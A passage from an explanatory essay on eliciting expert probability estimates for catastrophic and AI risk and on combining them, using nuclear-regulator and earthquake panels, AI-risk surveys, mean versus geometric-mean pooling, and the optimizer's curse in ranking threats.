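Predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the truth for middle estimates, and slightly less well across the whole range, including the unlikely values at either end. This is good evidence that the method works for ordinary forecasts, but weaker evidence that it works for rare disasters. In a second study, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Their estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues judged that the resulting recommendations held up well in hindsight.

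The method could reward forecasters for agreeing on an answer that none of them researched. If Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match, they could all write zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues rule out the poorly researched answers by assuming that at least one person always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. Forecasters of AI extinction have good reason to doubt the last assumption, because they have seen careful people reach answers many orders of magnitude apart.

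If they do doubt it, the reward can create false agreement. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster cares about the truth with strength α and about matching the others with strength π. The best answer is then a weighted average:

(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) ÷ (α + π).

Forecasters who want both to be accurate and to match another panel's median should report their own estimate if they expect that panel to agree with them. But suppose a worried forecaster believes 20% and a sceptic believes 0.1%, both expect the other panel's median to be 1%, and both care three times as much about matching that median as about being accurate. The worried forecaster should then report about 5.8% and the sceptic about 0.8%. The ratio between their answers falls from 200 to about 7, although neither has changed their mind.

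The reward can also discourage forecasters from using unusual evidence. A forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other panel hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large panels as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large panels help with missing information, but not with an argument that the others have read and found unconvincing.

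A better safeguard is to ask each forecaster for their own estimate and, separately, for a prediction of the other panel's. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call this shadowing. The XPT did something similar and paid for the predictions, so forecasters had no financial reason to disguise their own views.

### Formats for very small probabilities

If some people think in percentages and others in lottery odds, giving everyone the same format and examples of rare events should remove one source of disagreement. Members of the public gave hugely different estimates when asked for percentages than when asked for "1 in X" odds, which shows that the format can matter, but not which estimates were more accurate. The shared examples could also pull everyone towards the same wrong number.

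Researchers could test this by showing people how often some rare events happen and asking them to estimate the frequencies of others. Rodriguez's improved guess about bee and wasp stings is encouraging, but she was one person answering one question.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggested letting people choose the cut-offs themselves. Instead of asking for the chance of at least 800 million deaths, an interviewer might ask for the number of deaths that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, then the number with a 0.1% chance. This avoids suggesting an answer through the choice of cut-offs. But in the older experiments on ranges, people did worse when they set the cut-offs themselves than when researchers supplied a value and asked for its probability.

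One proposal is to break a rare event into a tree of conditional questions, so that forecasters mostly deal with familiar probabilities. Someone who can't tell one in a million from one in a billion may have a definite view on whether a step is closer to 10% or 50%. But two people's final estimates won't necessarily be closer, because their disagreements about the steps compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

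One proposal is for forecasters to practise on simulated worlds before giving probabilities below 1%, and to check their answers for contradictions. If someone gives war in the next three years a lower probability than war in just one of those years, at least one answer is wrong. Fixing such mistakes should improve accuracy, but two people can both be consistent and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a million.

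### How the nuclear regulator questioned its experts

The fullest trial of structured elicitation took place in NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) study of severe accidents at five American plants and its successor to WASH-1400. Analysts had data on pumps and valves, but much less on what happens after a core melts. They consulted experts informally for the first draft, and most reviewers objected. The NRC then had the work redone with a stricter procedure.

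The organisers assembled panels from national laboratories, universities, government and industry, and trained them to express uncertainty as probabilities. Specialists presented the evidence, and the experts discussed it, then had several weeks to study the material, consult others and do their own calculations. A trained interviewer questioned each expert in private, and each had to write down their reasons. The analysts then averaged the answers, giving each expert equal weight.

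In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, James Taylor (1990) sent the NRC's commissioners a review of NUREG-1150 by a committee under Herbert Kouts. The committee, which included Rasmussen, preferred the study's procedure to the usual one, in which analysts make their own judgements and don't always document them. It considered experiments and well-tested calculations better still, and worried that another panel might give different results.

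Some of the experts remained far apart after the training and discussion. They disagreed, for example, about whether molten debris would break through the steel containment shell at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Some thought it nearly always would and others thought it almost never would, under almost any conditions they were asked to assume. If three of five experts had said 95% and two had said 5%, the average would have been 59%, and replacing one pessimist with an optimist would have lowered it to 41%. The disagreement mattered because accidents of this kind accounted for about 90% of the deaths calculated for the plant.

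These experts had heard the same presentations and answered the same question, so they evidently disagreed about the physics, which elicitation could reveal but not settle. In another case, the combined answers about leaking pump seals clustered around two values far apart, and Kouts's committee was uneasy that the study had relied on opinion for something engineers could measure by experiment.

The procedure also had more ordinary weaknesses. Some experts had to supply several thousand numbers. The committee thought the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. One panel estimated how containments would fail under pressure that rose over hours, and the study's staff extended its answers to pressure that rose within seconds, without consulting the panel again. Of three experts asked whether a hot pipe would fail, only one gave a probability distribution.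 The other two gave verbal answers, and the committee couldn't see how the analysts had turned those into numbers.

### Why two earthquake studies disagreed

Two earthquake hazard studies from the 1980s showed how much a single panel member could affect a result. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated how often strong shaking would hit 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute did the same for most of those sites. The two studies' mean estimates differed widely at most sites, but their medians were much closer.

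The calculation included a model of how ground shaking weakens with distance. EPRI's team chose three models and gave them weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. Livermore asked five scientists to divide the weight among eight models. One model, G16-A3, received 20% of the total because the scientist who had developed it gave it all of the weight and the other four gave it none.

A fifth is enough to dominate a mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four experts put the chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 a year and one puts it at 1 in 1,000:

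0.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

The mean is about 21 times what four of the five believe, while the median is exactly what they believe.

In the review that Taylor passed on, Kouts's committee called this one expert's choice the dominant reason for Livermore's higher results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993 under Robert Budnitz, who had earlier helped review WASH-1400. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that such differences often came more from procedures than from earth science. But they wrote that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged for the gap between these two studies, and they chose to design a better procedure instead of looking for past errors.

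Livermore's experts had hardly talked to each other, partly because the laboratory didn't want to influence them. For the most complex questions, SSHAC recommended instead that a small team lead the experts through workshops, where people who favour a particular model present it and answer challenges. The panel members have to evaluate all the models, including their own. Listeners have to be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it, whether or not they accept it. The team then interviews each expert, shows the panel what the answers imply, and lets members revise their answers.

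In one procedure, experts answer every question twice, first for themselves and then for the whole community of informed scientists. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues explain in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998) that experts can agree on how opinion is distributed even when they disagree on the science. Members of an AI panel might likewise all accept that informed estimates run from far below one in a million to above 50%, but still disagree about where in that range the truth lies. Such agreement wouldn't narrow the range, but readers could still see the full extent of the disagreement if the organisers published the whole distribution.

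SSHAC's trial workshops suggest that forcing experts to pick a single option can exaggerate how much they disagree. When experts had to choose one model of ground shaking, they chose different ones. When they could divide weight among several, their answers were so similar that one participant found it "astonishing how much everyone now agrees".

The SSHAC workshops on earthquake hazard are better at producing stable results than at showing that those results are accurate. Strong earthquakes in the eastern United States are too rare for anyone to check the resulting probabilities soon. Reviewers for the National Academies described the procedure as a consistent, systematic way to get stable results, but stable results can still be wrong. SSHAC deliberately gives the experts the same data, models and reasoning, partly to justify weighting them equally. Their agreement provides less independent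 confirmation as they share more of this information.

SSHAC also allows the team to give less weight to an outlier, an expert whose answer is far from the others' and who can't support it with data or reasoning the others find solid. In an earlier study, one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking how many scientists in the whole field share such a view. If one in a hundred do, the expert should get a weight of one in a hundred, even on a panel of five. In the invented example above, that would reduce the mean from 21 times the majority's estimate to twice that estimate.

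This is reasonable for describing scientific opinion, but it doesn't bring experts' estimates closer together. It also lets the majority decide what counts as solid reasoning. Epler was in a minority when he warned about failed reactor shutdowns, and later experience supported him.

### Panels and language models on AI risk

Saeri and colleagues ran their three-round Delphi in late 2025, asking 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. The experts divided their probability among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming organisations carried on as usual, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for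 AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

These figures aren't comparable with a P(doom), because the XPT's threshold for an AI catastrophe was about 800 times as many deaths. Even within the study, two experts with the same beliefs could give different answers depending on whether they thought mainly about deaths, money or democracy. If each life is valued at $1 million, as in the first section's illustration, a million deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on one kind of harm.

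Listing 24 risks separately may have raised the experts' estimates. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The median LEAP expert gave only a 62% chance, by 2050, of an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Some of the difference comes from the wider definition of harm and from overlapping categories, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. But splitting the risk into many categories may also have raised the total, and several rounds of discussion might not correct that if everyone works from the same list.

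The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for its highest figure. That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers must have varied much more. If 100 experts had rated this risk, an interval that narrow would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points among their answers. Adding more experts would shrink the interval even if they disagreed just as much. The five-year horizon allows a partial check in 2030, at least for deaths and financial losses.

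*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA for smaller questions, such as the factors that determine the yearly damage from cyberattacks. Experts estimate each factor first assuming that attackers have no AI, then assuming that they have a system with a given score on a capability test. They give a best guess and a range each time, and a simulation combines these into a range for the total damage.

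Two experts who both expect AI to raise the success rate may then find that they disagree only about how much a high test score helps a real attacker, which researchers can investigate with experiments. Murray and colleagues also point out that a definite forecast can turn out to be clearly wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and losses barely change, the model needs correcting. They intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but that risk has no yearly losses to compare with the forecast.

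The detailed models also need many judgements. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on best current practice, although the European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for it. They note that Bayesian networks are hard to use partly because it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers from specialists. An event with five possible causes, each either present or absent, can need 2⁵ = 32 conditional probabilities, and a realistic network has many such events. NUREG-1150's experts faced a similar burden, but they were assessing nuclear reactors, which are much better understood than AI.

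Few people know enough about both AI and a particular danger to answer such questions, so Murray and colleagues have compared language models' estimates with those of human experts and are exploring the models as stand-ins. Researchers can ask a language model a thousand questions without fatigue affecting its answers, and can easily vary the wording to see whether the answers change. This could help them find estimates that depend on the question's format, or branches where a small change has a large effect on the total.

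When experts differ by several orders of magnitude, a language model can match their median and still be badly wrong, just as the reactor experts polled in 1957 may have been wrong. A stricter test than agreement with experts would use events that happened after the model's training ended, including enough rare ones to show whether its low probabilities are too low. Researchers also can't treat repeated answers from one model as a panel. The answers may agree closely, but if the model learned a mistake in training, they will probably all repeat it.

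## How medians and averages hide the spread

Experts can remain far apart even after the best questioning procedure, but whoever publishes the results usually wants one number. Suppose five experts put the probability of AI extinction at 1 in 100 billion, 1 in a million, 0.1%, 1% and 50%. Their answers span nearly eleven orders of magnitude, about as much as those in the XPT. A journalist could truthfully report the panel's typical estimate as 10%, 0.1% or 0.004%, depending on how the answers are combined.

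### Four ways to combine five answers

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 10.2%. The median is the middle answer, 0.1%. A trimmed mean is the average of the answers left after dropping an equal number from each end. Dropping one from each end leaves 1 in a million, 0.1% and 1%, which average 0.37%.

The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used, averages the logarithms of the odds. The five logarithms are very close to −11, −6, −3, −2 and 0, so

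(−11 − 6 − 3 − 2 + 0) ÷ 5 = −4.4.

Odds of 10^−4.4 are about 1 to 25,000, or 0.004%. The arithmetic mean is about 2,600 times higher. Changing one answer at a time shows which experts each method depends on:

| Method | Original answers | Lowest raised to 1 in a million | Middle raised to 1% | Highest cut to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
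| Trimmed mean | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.67% | 0.37% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.006% | 0.002% |

If the most sceptical of the five experts raises their estimate 100,000-fold, only the geometric mean of odds changes noticeably. It rises tenfold, because it averages the logarithms of the five experts' odds, and raising one of them by five orders of magnitude raises the average by one. The arithmetic mean barely changes because it depends almost entirely on the expert who said 50%.

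Real panels can be less sensitive to the choice of average. In Grilo's analysis of the XPT, the mean yearly risk of AI extinction was 0.12% and the geometric mean was 0.0055%. This factor of 22 is far smaller than the disagreement among the participants, but it is more than enough to change a policy.

### What each method assumes about the experts

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each method gives exactly the right answer. The arithmetic mean is right when the estimates describe alternative situations and only one of them is real. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the writer meant the English city and 80% if they meant the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Using the mean for the five AI experts therefore assumes that one of them has the correct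 analysis, that each is equally likely to be that person, and that the other four add nothing. The expert who said 50% then contributes ten percentage points to the mean.

If experts have independent evidence, the probability justified by their combined evidence can lie outside the range of their estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives the example of two experts who both start at 50% and move to 25% after each finds independent evidence. Their combined evidence justifies 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, it would justify 50%.

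For the five experts, this method can give almost any answer, depending on the probability they started from. If they all started from 1%, their combined evidence implies a risk of about 1 in 100 trillion. If they all started from 1 in a million, it implies 99%, because three of them must then have found very strong evidence of danger. The method is a poor fit for AI risk because experts mostly draw on the same arguments. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology (2024)* recommends some kind of average when evidence overlaps heavily.

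Forecasters who think the experts' evidence overlaps only partly often average the estimates and then move the result further from 50%, which is called extremizing. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts (2017)*, the simple mean is the most popular way to combine forecasts of yes-or-no events, but on average it is not extreme enough. Extremizing has improved scores in forecasting tournaments, but it treats 50% as the natural starting point, which is hard to justify for human extinction. Doubling the average logarithm of the five experts' odds would lower their combined estimate from 0.004%, or about 1 in 25,000, to 1 in 630 million.

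*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation (2021)* describes the geometric method as averaging the experts' evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that the method is exact if all the experts repeat the same evidence, or if two experts with separate evidence each report log-odds twice as large as that evidence justifies. The median and the trimmed mean rest on the looser assumption that the most extreme answers are the most likely to be mistakes, and that errors at the two ends roughly balance.

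### Arguments over which method is best

The main argument for the geometric method is that the arithmetic mean discards information. Changing one estimate from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in a million leaves the mean at 10.2%, even though an expert with good reasons for the lower figure knows something important.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme estimate doesn't have to come from strong evidence. No single answer can move the mean of a large panel very far, because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Logarithms have no such limits, so one careless expert can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero.

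The essay also shows that the geometric method can produce inconsistent results. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric method gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. An analyst can rescale the results to total 100%, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

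A commenter on the essay objected with the example of a lottery. Nine people correctly put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, so the mean is 1 in 100, which is far too high. Another commenter replied with a case in which the numbers are the same but the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine calculate how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. Because the ten estimates are identical in both cases, no formula that uses only those estimates can give the right answer in both.

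Two cases from earlier sections also point in opposite directions. Before operating experience settled the matter, the AEC's staff estimated the chance of a failed reactor shutdown at 1 in 1,000, and General Electric estimated it at about 1 in 400 trillion. The arithmetic mean of the two is 1 in 2,000, which happens to match the record up to 1983. The geometric mean is about 1 in 650 million, which is hundreds of thousands of times too low.

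The arithmetic mean is a poor summary of the forecasts for extinction from natural causes. Grilo's figures for the XPT, which exclude natural pandemics, give a mean of about 1 in 12,000 a year. That is seven times the probable upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated from humanity's long survival. One participant's forecast of about 50% by 2100 accounts for about 70% of the mean. The median, 1 in 1.6 million, and the geometric figure, 1 in 2.1 million, are both well below the limit.

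The mean therefore failed when someone guessed far too high, and the geometric method failed when someone guessed far too low. Nobody knows which mistake is more common in estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI.

Commenters beneath *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that the median and the geometric method consistently beat the mean on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But few ordinary forecasting questions involve probabilities like 1 in 100 billion, where the methods differ most.

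The choice of summary figure also depends on its use. Expected damage is proportional to probability, which is a reason to use the arithmetic mean in cost-benefit calculations. In the first section's example, a $10 trillion restriction that halves the risk is worth its price if the risk is above 0.25%. The five experts' mean and trimmed mean are above that threshold, but their median and geometric figure are not.

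Wrongly choosing the geometric method can lead to a larger loss than wrongly choosing the arithmetic one. Tammet and colleagues measure the loss in a betting game, where losing one bit per round means ending each round with half as much money as someone who knows the true probability. In their simulations, where most estimates were moderate, using the wrong method lost at most about 0.02 bits when one of the two was exactly right. For the five AI experts, the geometric method gives 0.004% and the arithmetic method gives 10.2%. Betting on 0.004% when the truth is 10.2% would lose about one bit, while the opposite mistake would lose about 0.16.

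### When someone answers zero

If the most sceptical expert had answered exactly zero, the geometric mean of odds would be zero regardless of the other four answers. Similarly, a single answer of 100% would make the combined estimate 100%. If one expert answered zero and another answered 100%, the geometric mean would be undefined.

Analysts can replace an estimate of zero with a tiny number or leave that expert out. Replacing the lowest answer with 1 in a quadrillion gives a geometric mean of 0.0006%. Leaving that expert out gives 0.18%, almost 300 times higher. The replacement doesn't noticeably change the arithmetic mean or the median, but leaving the expert out raises the median from 0.1% to 0.55%.

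Leaving out an expert who answered zero treats the most confident sceptic as having no opinion, while replacing the zero substitutes a number the analyst made up for the expert's view. A panel that includes zeros therefore has no single correct geometric mean, and readers need to know how many people answered zero and how the analyst handled those answers.

### How reports lose the disagreement

Any single figure leaves out the spread of estimates, and the median hides it more than most. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the XPT results, it reported that the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Those figures show the sixfold difference between the groups but not the much larger disagreement within them. Most people who repeat a headline figure don't see that disagreement because they never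 open the raw data.

"Experts say there is a 5% chance" misleadingly suggests a shared opinion. The median would be 5% if five experts all said 5%, but also if two said one in a billion, one said 5% and two said 90%. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, but the mean was 14.4%, which suggests that a minority gave much higher answers.

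Charts can hide how much the sceptics disagree. If a chart 10 centimetres tall runs from 0 to 100%, the expert who said 50% appears halfway up and the one who said 1% is a millimetre above the bottom. The other three are all within a tenth of a millimetre of the axis, although they differ by a factor of 100 million. The half of the XPT superforecasters who gave less than 0.38% for 2100 would be bunched together in the same way, and their estimates span more than eight orders of magnitude.

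Cutting off a plot's axis can hide the highest estimates. The tournament's full report ended many of its plots slightly above the 95th percentile of participants' answers, as a footnote explained. One reader thought the highest superforecaster estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 10%, where the plot ended, but it was 21.9%. The report also gave a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points around a median of 0.0001%. The standard deviation reflects a few high answers and doesn't show how far apart the low ones are.

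Dropping outliers can change the result as much as switching methods. Removing the expert who said 50% lowers the example's arithmetic mean from 10.2% to 0.28%, and removing the one who said 1 in 100 billion raises the geometric figure from 0.004% to 0.18%. An analyst who had already decided that one of these answers was unreasonable could remove it and describe the step as data cleaning.

Combining answers to different questions does the opposite, making people seem to disagree when they don't. *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a set of slides on common mistakes, warns against pooling estimates that cover different periods, or pooling estimates of extinction with estimates of collapse.

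### Does ranking threats inflate the top one?

Hiding uncertainty can also mislead people who compare several dangers. If they choose the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the item.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, gives a simple example. Threat A has a true extinction probability of 0.25% and threat B has 1%. An evaluator estimates B almost correctly at 1.1% but overestimates A eightfold, at 2%, so A comes out on top.

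To see how large the effect might be, titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks 100 threats:

1. Each threat gets a true probability drawn from a power law, with a minimum of 1 in 10 million. Threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
2. The evaluator's estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error. The errors follow a lognormal distribution centred on no error, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
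3. The evaluator picks the threat with the highest estimate.

Across thousands of runs, the top-ranked threat typically seemed to have a probability of about 1 in 100 when the true figure was around 1 in a million. The median overestimate was about 60,000-fold. It was this large because the largest of 100 normally distributed errors is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above average, which here means five orders of magnitude. The true risks vary much less, with the most dangerous threat typically at about 1 in 70,000, so the evaluator mostly picks the threat with the largest error.

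The result depends heavily on the size of the errors and the number of threats:

| Change to the model | Effect on the top threat's overestimate |
|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | Falls to about 1,000-fold |
| 1,000 threats | Rises to about a million-fold |
| Standard deviation one order of magnitude larger or smaller | Rises or falls by a factor of roughly 100 |
| Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold on average | Still at least tenfold |

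In another version, the errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude for half the threats and two orders for the other half. The top threat from the more uncertain half typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top one from the better-understood half, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. titotal points out that Toby Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. If Ord also considered the AI estimate much more uncertain, correcting for the curse could reverse the order.

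### Replies to the model

A commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the inputs fully explain the result, because the model allows huge errors but puts nearly all the true risks within two orders of magnitude. titotal reran the model with smaller errors and true risks spread over about seven orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate fell to a little over 100-fold. That is still large, but the correction shrank by a factor of several hundred after two moderate changes, so it is too unstable to apply to anyone's P(doom).

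Another commenter, Jack_S, argued that the model practically rules out a serious threat from the start. The objection is strong because no estimate can exceed 100%, so a threat can be overestimated 50,000-fold only if its true probability is below 1 in 50,000. The simulation shows how wrong evaluators would be if nearly all threats were tiny, but whether they are is what the experts disagree about. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, but those curves compare large and small events of one kind. titotal calls the power law the assumption most likely to make the argument fail.

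The model's top threat tends to change from run to run, whereas AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics keep appearing near the top of real rankings. titotal's article suggests researchers in this field influence one another, so an early overestimate could have spread. Jack_S doubted this could explain why people with unrelated backgrounds came to worry about AI, and thought the arguments had largely persuaded them.

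The weakest premise of titotal's model is that the spread of experts' estimates measures the size of their errors. This is true only under special conditions, and may not hold if experts share errors. If the errors are independent and centred on the truth, as the model assumes, averaging many people's answers on a logarithmic scale removes nearly all of the error. With 156 non-zero XPT answers and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the average would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. Grilo's geometric figure, equivalent to roughly 0.4% by 2100, would then be nearly right, and ranking threats by such averages would barely inflate the estimate for the top one.

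If experts share an error, averaging their estimates doesn't remove it, and the spread doesn't reveal it. They could all agree on 5% and be wrong by a factor of 50,000. The error could therefore be much larger or much smaller than their disagreement, and the estimates could be too high or too low.

Some of the spread comes from people who are pessimistic or optimistic about every threat. Someone who overestimates every threat 100-fold adds to the disagreement about AI but still ranks the threats correctly. Only errors that vary from one threat to another create the curse. The XPT's raw data could help separate the two kinds of error, because the same people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and natural causes.

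The general warning still holds despite these objections. Anyone who has compared many poorly understood dangers should expect the highest estimate to be too high, especially if it is also the least certain. But as the commenter MaxReith observed, when all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to choose. Correcting for the optimizer's curse then lowers that threat's estimated probability without changing its rank.

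### What an honest report should show

With only five experts, the best summary is a list of their five answers. Larger panels need a chart with a dot for every answer on a logarithmic scale. Plotting odds instead of probabilities on that scale can also keep the differences between 50% and 99% visible. *Striking a Balance (2024)* compares displays at five levels of detail, from every individual forecast to a single statistical summary. A chart of all the answers beside a short summary would serve both readers who want only the main result and those who want to check it.

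The chart should show zeros separately, with a count. The report should give the exact wording of the question, including the event, the deadline, any assumed scenario, and whether people answered in percentages or as "1 in X". It should also give the number of people in each group, because when organisers pool superforecasters and AI experts, the combined median depends partly on how many of each they happened to recruit.

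Finally, the report should combine the answers in more than one way. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, focuses on the median in its survey of economic forecasters but also publishes the full history of the means. For extinction risk, the report should give the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds, and note how the analyst treated zeros. If the results fall on opposite sides of a threshold that matters for a decision, the report should also give the share of experts above it. In the five-expert example, two experts gave estimates high enough to justify the $10 trillion restriction.
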